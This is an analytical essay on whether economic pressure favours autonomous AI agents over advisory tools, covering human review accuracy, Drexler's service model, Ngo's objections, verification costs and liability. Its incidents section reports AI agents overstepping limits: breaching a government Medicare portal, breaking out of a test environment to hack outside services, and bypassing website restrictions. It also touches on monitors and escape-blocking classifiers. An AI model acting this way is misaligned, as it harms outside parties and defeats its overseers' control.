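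A firm can often do better by choosing which cases the person reviews. Suppose the AI gets 99% of routine cases right but only 79% of hard ones, and a fifth of the cases are hard. The AI alone is then right 95% of the time. If a reviewer corrects half of the errors but changes 5% of the right answers to wrong ones, reviewing every case lowers overall accuracy to about 92.8%, while reviewing only the hard cases raises it to about 96.3%. This works only if the firm can tell which cases are hard.

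People are most likely to pass this test when they know something the AI doesn't. A salesperson who has heard that a client is about to cut its budget can correct a proposal that otherwise looks perfect. The same is true when aims are unclear, because a client may not know what a good bathroom design is until they see one. OpenAI's researchers stepped in at least once during most of their agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and they may have been giving this kind of direction.

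Choosing among good options is also fairly safe. Nickel says people can help by choosing between moves that an engine rates equally and by comparing several engines. If the options really are about equally good, a poor choice does little harm, and a person with some extra knowledge may pick the best one. However, people can still trust the ratings too much. In one 2014 game, a player accepted the engines' assessment that the position was a draw and missed a winning attack, which his opponent had seen on another engine.

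People may notice that a case is unusual without knowing what to do about it, which weakens the argument for human judgment in such cases. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study of three difficult tasks that used examples unlike the AI's training data. Even on these examples, people working with the AI did not outperform the AI alone.

Dividing the work between a person and AI may help more than having the person approve what the AI does. For example, an editor who chooses the subject of an article and lets AI write it doesn't have to overrule the AI sentence by sentence. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments could explain the difference. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to show a reliable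 gain.

Better models do move the boundary. As p rises, a reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change by mistake, and the remaining errors are probably harder to spot. The reviewer can avoid doing harm by almost never overruling the AI, but then the firm is paying for a review that changes almost nothing. The two meta-analyses can't show how fast this is happening outside chess, because their confidence intervals overlap and they cover different tasks.

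A better model alone doesn't give an agent information that only the salesperson has heard. The salesperson keeps that advantage until the firm gives the agent access to their calls and email or lets it ask the client directly.

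## Could many narrow tools replace a general agent?

A firm could divide its work among many systems that each do a limited job, instead of giving it all to one general agent. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) makes the fullest case that such a collection could do everything a general agent could and compete with it economically.

### General ability as a set of services

A service, in Drexler's sense, performs a bounded task with a defined purpose, limited resources and an end. Translation is a typical example. A program may need to know a lot of history and chemistry to translate a difficult passage well, but that knowledge doesn't extend its task beyond translating the text.

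Drexler calls the full collection "comprehensive AI services". It is general because it includes services that develop new ones. A customer describes a need, and development systems ask questions, propose a design, build and test it, and later improve it using feedback.

Drexler uses the same idea to argue that AI can speed up its own development without a unified agent. AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as designing chips, inventing training methods and building benchmarks. If AI can eventually speed up every human task, it can speed up each of these separately. The field then improves faster and faster without any single program rewriting itself. In 2019, researchers already used algorithms to search for better network designs, but people still had to define the range of designs to search.

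Drexler considers "AGI agents" unnecessary. These have general intelligence, pursue open-ended goals and modify themselves, so they are a narrower category than Karnofsky's agents. Drexler counts self-driving cars as service providers and expects developers to sell "stable, task-focused agents", so many of his services are agents by Karnofsky's definition. If Drexler is right, customers can get tasks done without buying one system that does everything, but tools that only give advice could still lose to task-focused agents.

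### Why services might keep up

Drexler argues that customers pay for results, such as getting a car driven or a spacecraft designed. If services can deliver these, he sees "no compelling, practical motivation" to build a riskier general agent. He adds that a general agent would be no simpler to build, because it would need all the same abilities internally.

He also denies that bounded tasks have to be slow. Both providing a service and developing one "must be completed without undue cost or delay", so developers optimize partly for speed. A system optimized for one task also wastes less effort on anything else.

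Drexler distinguishes three ways for people to be involved in a process. Participation means acting inside the process, which may cause delays. Guidance means setting objectives and judging results, and monitoring means watching for problems that call for intervention. Guidance and monitoring can happen outside the main loop, so they "need not impose delays". However, Drexler makes this argument about basic AI research, whose results do not directly affect the world until somebody builds an application. He says applications raise different concerns and often need extensive human involvement, so the argument does not show that a hospital or a bank could avoid delays in the same way.

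Sharing experience can reduce the human advice each agent needs. Suppose delivery robots encounter 1,000 kinds of awkward situation, and each kind requires two minutes of advice the first time. A robot that learns alone needs about 33 hours of a person's time. If 1,000 robots share what they learn, the average is two minutes per robot.

Drexler distinguishes tactical decisions from strategic ones. He accepts that firms and armies may lose if they refuse to let AI control high-frequency trades or defensive missiles. Strategic decisions, he argues, are less urgent, and mistakes in them do more harm. He also writes, "If AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options." A leader in a hurry could choose from a list of good options, or approve a strategy in advance that lets machines respond fast. This is a good argument for keeping people in charge of a few large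 decisions, but it helps little when someone has to approve hundreds of small ones, because the delays add up.

### What happens when a new task appears?

Bostrom objected that with special-purpose software, new tasks would appear before programmers had covered the old ones. Drexler's answer is to automate both finding a suitable service and creating one if none exists.

In Drexler's proposal, a system describes each task and each service as a long list of numbers, which works like a position on a map with many dimensions. Similar tasks and services get nearby positions, so the system can send a task to the nearest service. Drexler cites a search algorithm that finds 100 near neighbors among more than ten million items in milliseconds. If no service is close enough, the task goes to a slower system that trains a new one. If that fails, the task goes to a broader research system that can try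 new designs and training data.

Building narrow services as they are needed answers Bostrom in principle, but the first customer has to wait and somebody has to pay for development. Suppose a new service costs $10,000 to build and then saves $5 per task compared with a general system. It pays for itself after 2,000 tasks. A company that processes invoices may easily reach that number, but one that needs to move a single unusual machine across a border will prefer a system that can already attempt the job.

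### Ngo's objections

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) expected services to replace people in most mentally demanding jobs well before a single superhuman general system appeared. But he thought Drexler faced a dilemma, because more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

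Ngo's main reason is that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that kept changing. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He allowed that an advanced system might have separate modules, but argued that requiring people to specify or understand how the modules connect would make it uncompetitive. Systems trained end to end, with every part adjusted together to improve the final result, were already beating systems with parts that people had designed. Gwern also expects integration and end-to-end training to win.

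Each handoff between narrow tools may lose or distort information, so the tools must make fewer mistakes in their own steps to match a general system. Suppose a general system does ten steps and gets each one right 98% of the time, so it completes the whole job 81.7% of the time. Ten specialist tools doing the same steps must hand off their work nine times. The table shows the highest error rate each specialist can have and still match the general system.

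| Chance of an error at each joint | Highest error rate each specialist can have |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 2% | 0.2% |
| 3% | Cannot match it, even with no errors |

If handoffs between tools fail 1% of the time, the specialized tools need an error rate a little over half that of the general system to match it. This is plausible for a well-understood task such as reading a standard form. It is much less plausible for an essay, where the information one tool must pass to the next is hard to write down.

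Drexler had already argued that end-to-end training has limits of its own. Driving data rarely includes a child chasing a ball, which is common in playgrounds, so a self-driving car would benefit from a separate model of human behavior trained on many settings. He also pointed to a translation system with thousands of small networks, called experts, and a manager that picks several of them for each fragment of text. During training, the experts came to specialize in different features of language without being assigned them. The example supports Drexler's claim that specialization is efficient, but it supports Ngo's point about learned connections at least as well, because the training process chose the divisions and the experts were trained together inside one system.

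Ngo also expected pressure to remove people. If one AI recommends a strategy and another carries it out, and a chief executive can't improve on either, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The company's AI services then merge into one system that acts for the company, perhaps with an unlimited goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

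A commenter replied that a human executive wouldn't have to slow a company much, because the AI adviser would do most of the thinking. The executive could follow its advice the way a driver follows Google Maps unless a road is obviously closed. Ngo answered that the AI would then be the real chief executive, and the person would be more like a board of directors, ready to stop it. The commenter agreed that the larger dispute depended on how well complex tasks could be divided.

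### What language models changed

The first paper on GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model, appeared a month after Drexler's report. Drexler reviewed the report in 2023 and wrote that he had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services, whereas one language model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He thought this significantly, though not decisively, undercut his argument that a general agent would be more complex than a set of services. He also thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had expected and that somebody would probably build them. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unitary agent would be more valuable.

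*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* identifies the same gap. It interprets the report as describing a world in which developers train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. In practice, they train a large "foundation model" once and adapt it cheaply to almost any task. This removes most of the cost of building a service for each new job, which helps Drexler's customers, but it relies on the kind of general system that Bostrom expected to win.

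Drexler predicted reasonably well how companies would organize their products. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he writes that systems with many components have become dominant and that coordinating those components has become central. Since May 2026, for example, Claude Code has been able to plan a job, divide it among hundreds of sub-agents working in parallel, and check their output. The sub-agents use ordinary software for searching, editing and testing. Each sub-agent has a limited assignment, but a general model can fill all these roles.

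The experiments on diagnosis and research suggest that dividing roles can help even when one model plays them all. Having o3 act as a panel of doctors made diagnosis much cheaper without reducing accuracy. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well when it designed experiments for a separate coding agent as when it did everything itself, but dividing the work cost nearly twice as much. The handoff may have worked well partly because both sides used the same model and communicated in ordinary language, which people can also read. Ngo's argument that connecting systems in ways people can understand would be very uncompetitive therefore looks too strong, at least for tasks that models can describe in words.

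Other work supports his point about integration. Anthropic's Jack Clark (2026), in *My agents are working. Are yours?*, describes trying for years to get Claude to build a searchable archive of his newsletter. In January 2026, an agent collected the articles, installed the software, built the search system and made an interface in under an hour. A year earlier, Claude could already do the individual parts but couldn't put them together, so they were of little use to Clark.

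### Do tools and agents specialize?

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argued in 2023 that tools and agents specialize more than they compete. He claimed that most of a system's intelligence comes from an "intelligence forklift", a very large model trained to predict a fixed collection of data, which he estimated takes 99.9% of the computing. A light "adapter", made with further training and instructions, then turns the model into a chatbot or a stock-trading agent.

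Barak's reason is that learning by action is slow. A large model might need 3.6 trillion training steps, and taking an action and waiting for a reward at each one would take about 114,000 years at one second per step. A million copies practicing in parallel would need about six weeks, so the argument is strongest where developers can't simulate the work. The argument is also about how much computing goes to learning by action, which may be a poor guide to how much that learning adds to a model's usefulness. For example, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to make a model far better at math after it had already learned by predicting text.

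Barak expected agents to write code, drive cars and trade. He did not claim that tools alone could provide the same economic benefits as agents, or that people must always remain in the loop. His argument weakens Gwern's claim that agency is the main route to intelligence, but it may strengthen the economic pressure toward agents. If the forklift costs $100 million and accounts for 99.9% of the total, the adapter costs only about $100,000, so a company that has already built a tool can add an agent for very little. Another participant in the same discussion similarly said that predictors are easy to turn into agents and that competition encourages people to do so.

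### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, wants the most capable systems to remain non-agentic. In 2025, he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals in the world. One part would generate theories that could explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. For example, if a doctor asked about a patient's fever, it would estimate how likely each possible cause is. Its training would not reward it for getting the doctor to choose a particular treatment.

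Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to help human scientists, including AI safety researchers, by proposing explanations and useful experiments. It could also act as a guardrail for agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high. This second use assumes that companies will continue to run agents. Scientist AI would then complement agents, and its customers could still use agents to complete tasks.

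The 2025 paper is a research plan with no performance results, so it can't show whether a Scientist AI would predict as well as an ordinary model of the same cost. As a guardrail, a Scientist AI would have to compete with existing products such as Anthropic's automated check. A company that can buy one of these cheaply would want evidence that a Scientist AI catches more problems or interrupts work less often. As a research assistant, it would face the usual delay if people had to run its experiments, but this delay matters little when an experiment takes weeks.

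### Useful action without strong goals

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, raised a different objection in 2022. She argued that even if economic pressure favors useful systems, it does not necessarily favor systems that pursue goals strongly. A system can be useful by following procedures and habits, as many employees do, without trying to push the world as far as possible toward one outcome.

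For example, an employer wants a payroll agent to pay 500 people correctly every month, and to report the problem if the bank's website is down. An agent whose only goal was to make the payments might look for somebody else's password instead. The employer would pay less for that agent, or nothing at all, so in this case the market favors an agent that pursues the goal less strongly.

The market won't always do so. An agent that gives up at the first error message is worth little, and customers may reward persistence without noticing when it goes too far. Developers also train agents on long tasks, where finding a way around obstacles earns more reward. Still, Grace's distinction limits what the economic argument can prove. Even without strong goals, the payroll agent can take business from a tool that only calculates payments. Competition may therefore replace tools with agents without producing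 the open-ended goal-seekers that worry Bostrom and Drexler.

### What composition keeps and what it loses

A firm that builds a system from many services can limit what each one does. For example, it can give the service that reads invoices no access to the bank account, and set a spending limit for the service that orders supplies. It can also test each service separately and replace one that performs badly. The firm can get these benefits even if the services are agents or all run on the same model.

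However, a system made of bounded parts may not be bounded itself. Ngo worried that the overseer, the system that assigns work to all the others, might need a broad understanding of the world and a very long time horizon to carry out complex plans. A program told to keep increasing sales could pursue that goal for years through thousands of small assignments, each of which looks limited. Drexler would probably divide the overseer into services too, which again raises the question of whether the divided version can compete.

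Narrow services can also pass results directly to one another without a person in between, and under the chaining model, much of the saving comes from doing this. In Claude Code, for example, an automated check replaced many human approvals. That check is itself a narrow service, so a design can stay modular even when a person no longer approves each step.

Drexler's later proposal leaves one important step to people, the choice of plan. In a passage Clark quotes, competing models suggest plans, people choose among them with advice from other AI systems, and specialized systems carry out the chosen plan with defined authority and resources. Drexler compares this to the way human organizations sent spacecraft to the Moon, even though nobody understood every part of the project. Choosing a plan once takes much less time than approving every step, so a firm could probably accept the delay in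 most markets.

But nothing in the design forces the firm to keep even the choice of tasks. Clark sets research agents to work before a hike and reads their reports afterward, so he still chooses what they study. He expects to build "lieutenant agents" next, which would hand out work while he sleeps. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* points out that Drexler does not claim agentic systems are impossible, and Clark wants them simply to avoid wasting the hours when he isn't there to give instructions.

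## Do errors and liability cancel the agent's advantage?

A firm that hands more of its work to agents also takes on the risk of their mistakes. If the firm has to pay for those mistakes, it has a commercial reason to keep people in control, even if no law requires it.

### The business case for control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this argument in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do. They expect market forces to cause this, because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense", and they want regulation where market forces are not enough.

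They don't defend requiring human approval for every action. They think that people would either approve actions without checking them or the system would lose to a less safe competitor, so they concede much of the economic argument's claim about speed. They prefer cheaper controls, such as audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system when it passes a preset limit, and restricting a program's access to what its task requires.

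Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is the self-driving car industry, where they believe safety helped cause success. Waymo was cautious and now leads in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit.

This is a small sample, and regulators revoked Cruise's license, so the case is partly evidence for rules. A bigger problem for defenders of tools is that Waymo's cars drive themselves, which makes them agents by Karnofsky's definition. They compete with human drivers who use Google Maps. The case suggests that a well-controlled agent can beat badly controlled ones, but not that a tool can beat an agent.

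Narayanan and Kapoor also explain when markets fail to reward safety. Companies in the American garment, meatpacking and steamboat industries once competed by cutting safety, because workers and customers suffered the harm from accidents and could not easily judge the danger. This competition ended when regulation made the companies pay for accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so they don't answer Gwern's example of drones.

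### Agency costs

Economists call the losses and expenses of delegating work "agency costs". They include the cost of monitoring, the cost of guarantees, and the losses from bad decisions that nobody prevents. For example, a homeowner may pay a surveyor to inspect a builder's work, pay more for a builder who offers a guarantee, and still end up with a crooked wall.

Delegating to an AI agent has the same costs as delegating to an employee, but some of the usual remedies don't work. An employee who could lose a bonus or a job has a reason to be careful. An AI agent has no savings or career to lose, so any guarantee has to come from its developer or the firm that runs it. Thousands of copies can also make the same mistake at once. But a firm can record everything an agent does, which makes monitoring easier.

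Tools have agency costs too, because the employer still delegates to the person who reads the advice. That person may accept the advice without checking it, as in Huang and colleagues' model. So a tool is better only if it lowers the total cost of errors and supervision by more than the agent would save.

### Why firms might skip the checks

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the market will often favor too little control. Their model compares two costs for each task:

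cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until an error shows ÷ expert's experience

If computing power and knowledge both double, the cost to automate falls by three quarters, while the cost to verify stays the same. More experienced experts work faster but may not cost less per check. For example, an expert with twice the experience and three times the wage costs 50% more.

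A firm automates a task when AI costs less than a worker, and it can afford to verify the result when checking costs less than its verification budget. This gives four combinations:

| | Checking fits the budget | Checking exceeds the budget |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a worker | AI does the work and people check it | AI does the work without adequate checks |
| AI costs more than a worker | People do work that others can check | People do work that is too costly to check |

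Catalini and colleagues use the term "runaway risk zone" for work that AI can do cheaply but that is expensive to check. Suppose a worker charges $60 to review a contract, AI can do it for $80, and checking the AI's review costs another $50. The firm uses the worker. If the AI's price falls to $20, a checked review costs $70, still more than the worker charges, but an unchecked one costs only $20. If the worker makes no mistakes, the firm gains from using unchecked AI as long as it expects to pay less than $40 per contract for the AI's errors.

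So a firm with high verification costs will skip the checks only if it also expects to bear little of the damage. Catalini and colleagues similarly describe firms that accept a risk because failure would cost them less than verification.

Cheaper automation can also offset the cost of checking. If the AI's price falls to $2, a checked review costs $52 and becomes cheaper than the worker. The simplified version of the model leaves out this effect because it treats the verification budget as given.

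Catalini and colleagues expect verification to get harder as AI takes over the routine work that trains future experts. In the simplified model, experience grows with practice and fades at a constant rate. If people get half as much practice, their experience eventually falls by half and the cost of each check doubles, unless wages fall or simulated practice makes up the difference. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This figure fits their account, but it measures employment rather than the ability to catch errors.

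They describe the hidden risk as work that passes tests and meets targets but fails to do what people wanted. Its volume is:

share of work that departs from people's intentions × share left unverified × total agent work

If 5% of agents' work departs from what people wanted and firms leave 40% of the work unverified, 1,000 hours of agent work contain 20 hours of undetected failures. Those hours may look productive until the damage appears. For example, a program might pass all its tests but contain a security flaw that nobody discovers for years.

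A firm could use AI to check the agent's work, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the agent and the checker may share blind spots. Suppose an agent makes errors in 2% of tasks. A checker that misses 10% of them leaves errors in 0.2% of tasks, while one that misses 60% because it shares the agent's blind spots leaves errors in 1.2%. The AI judge in the freelance benchmark had this problem with 3D models. Catalini and colleagues assume that the penalty for shared blind spots is large, but it probably varies a lot between tasks.

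### Who paid when automated systems failed?

On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost more than $460 million and later paid a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC (2013), the US markets regulator. *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) reported that the loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy. The faulty program was ordinary software rather than AI, but it acted without waiting for people.

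Knight bore most of the cost, so it had a strong reason to prevent the error. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a fault, but nobody acted on them. The SEC criticized Knight for lacking automatic safeguards, such as a check that compared the orders entering its system with those leaving it. The episode supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for control, but not a return to human approval of each trade.

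Even a loss this large may not cancel the advantage of speed. One such loss every ten years, or about 2,500 trading days, averages $184,000 a day. A firm that earned more than this per day from automated trading would still gain overall, provided it survived the loss.

Other people bore more of the harm in Australia. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed public and non-public files in a government portal for Medicare statistics. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that three other government systems may have been breached and that the prime minister complained OpenAI had been slow to disclose the incident. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes delays and worries among Australian officials. The government got no benefit from the agent's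 work but had to deal with the consequences.

OpenAI bore much more of the cost of an incident in July. Its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four unnamed services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" from the new security requirements, but gives no dollar figure.

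Further restrictions followed on August 7, after OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. In the training work OpenAI analyzed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the next week. Researchers shifted computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that total computing use fell by only about 2%. The restrictions still caused some loss, since researchers presumably valued the Astra work more, but the loss was much smaller than the 59.2% drop suggests. OpenAI has since released Astra.

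Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic suspended live web access for its internal evaluations in October. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on other sites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact as minimal. Still, the suspension made Anthropic's tests less realistic, and the agencies had to deal with actions they hadn't requested.

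The AI incidents led OpenAI and Anthropic to restrict their agents, even though outsiders bore some of the harm. Harming others can also hurt a company through bad publicity and the threat of regulation, and both companies had their own reasons to worry about losing control of their models. A less prominent company might have felt less pressure.

Neither company went back to having a person approve every action. OpenAI isolated its research systems and expanded automated monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an agent's attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Errors made autonomous agents slower and more expensive to deploy, but the companies spent money on controlling agents rather than replacing them with tools.

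OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. If that ratio held for the earlier example, where the agent uses $8 of computing per task, monitoring would add $1.60, a small part of the $30.80 saving. This suggests that some verification can get cheaper as computing does, contrary to the simplest version of Catalini and colleagues' model. But OpenAI's monitors are designed to detect dangerous behavior, and they might not flag an agent that miscalculates a tax bill.

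### How liability changes the choice

In the same example, the agent becomes the worse purchase once an undetected error costs the buyer more than about $2,050. If the buyer pays only 10% of the damage, the agent remains the cheaper choice until an error does about $20,500 of damage. Under that arrangement, if each error does $10,000 of damage, the buyer gains about $16 per task by using the agent, while society as a whole loses about $119. Competition will then favor the agent despite the net loss to society.

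Full liability would remove this gap. With insurance, the firm would also see the cost of errors before anything went wrong. If each error costs $10,000, the expected loss per task is $200 with the agent and $50 with the tool. An insurer charging these amounts would add $150 per task to the agent's relative cost, nearly five times what the agent saves. If each error cost $100, the insurer would add only $1.50, so insurance would discourage agents mainly where errors are expensive.

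Insurers can set such prices only if they know how often each system fails. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend standardized incident reports and records that auditors can check. If every firm paid the same premium, careful firms would subsidize careless ones and have less reason to pay for verification.

Contracts can move the cost of errors to the supplier. Catalini and colleagues expect AI companies to sell finished results instead of access to software, and to compete on their ability to insure those results. If the agent missed errors in 2% of tasks, this insurance would cost the supplier about $10 per task at $500 per error, or $100 at $5,000 per error. Customers who couldn't measure the error rate themselves could treat a supplier's refusal to insure results at a reasonable price as a warning.

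Liability works less well for rare disasters. Suppose a firm with $1 million in assets has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year, but the firm can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $1,000 a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention unless the law requires insurance or safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor also recognize that a careless company's eventual bankruptcy is little comfort if its AI has already caused a catastrophe.

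### When is a tool the better purchase?

A tool is the better purchase when the agent's extra undetected errors cost the buyer more than the agent saves. The table applies the earlier break-even calculation to several invented cases. Each entry shows how much one error would have to cost for the tool and the agent to be equally expensive.

| Saving per task with the agent | 0.1 points more undetected errors | 1 point more | 5 points more |
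|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $200 |
| $30 | $30,000 | $3,000 | $600 |
| $300 | $300,000 | $30,000 | $6,000 |

An agent that saves $10 on each expense claim but misses one more error per hundred claims is worth buying, because an error in an expense claim rarely costs $1,000. The same saving and error rate would not justify using an agent to pay new suppliers if a typical mistake sends $20,000 to a fraudster.

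Errors that take a long time to appear are also more expensive, because the agent can repeat them in the meantime. An agent that handles 100 claims a day and makes one more error per hundred than a person with a tool adds one extra error each working day, so a firm that discovers the problem after a year of 250 working days has 250 extra errors to correct.

The tool's advantage disappears if its user doesn't catch errors. A person who approves almost everything, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, adds wage costs without lowering the error rate much. As the difference in error rates approaches zero, the break-even cost grows without limit. A hospital that buys a tool for safety therefore needs evidence that its doctors correct the tool's mistakes.

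Often only one step is dangerous, and the firm can assign that step to a person. If an agent prepares supplier payments and an employee earning $60 an hour spends a minute confirming each one, the check costs about $1 and leaves $9 of the $10 saving. The agent is then a better purchase than a tool, provided the employee can spot a false bank account in that minute. A tool is the better choice when mistakes are serious at almost every step, or when they stay hidden for years, as in choosing a patient's long-term treatment.
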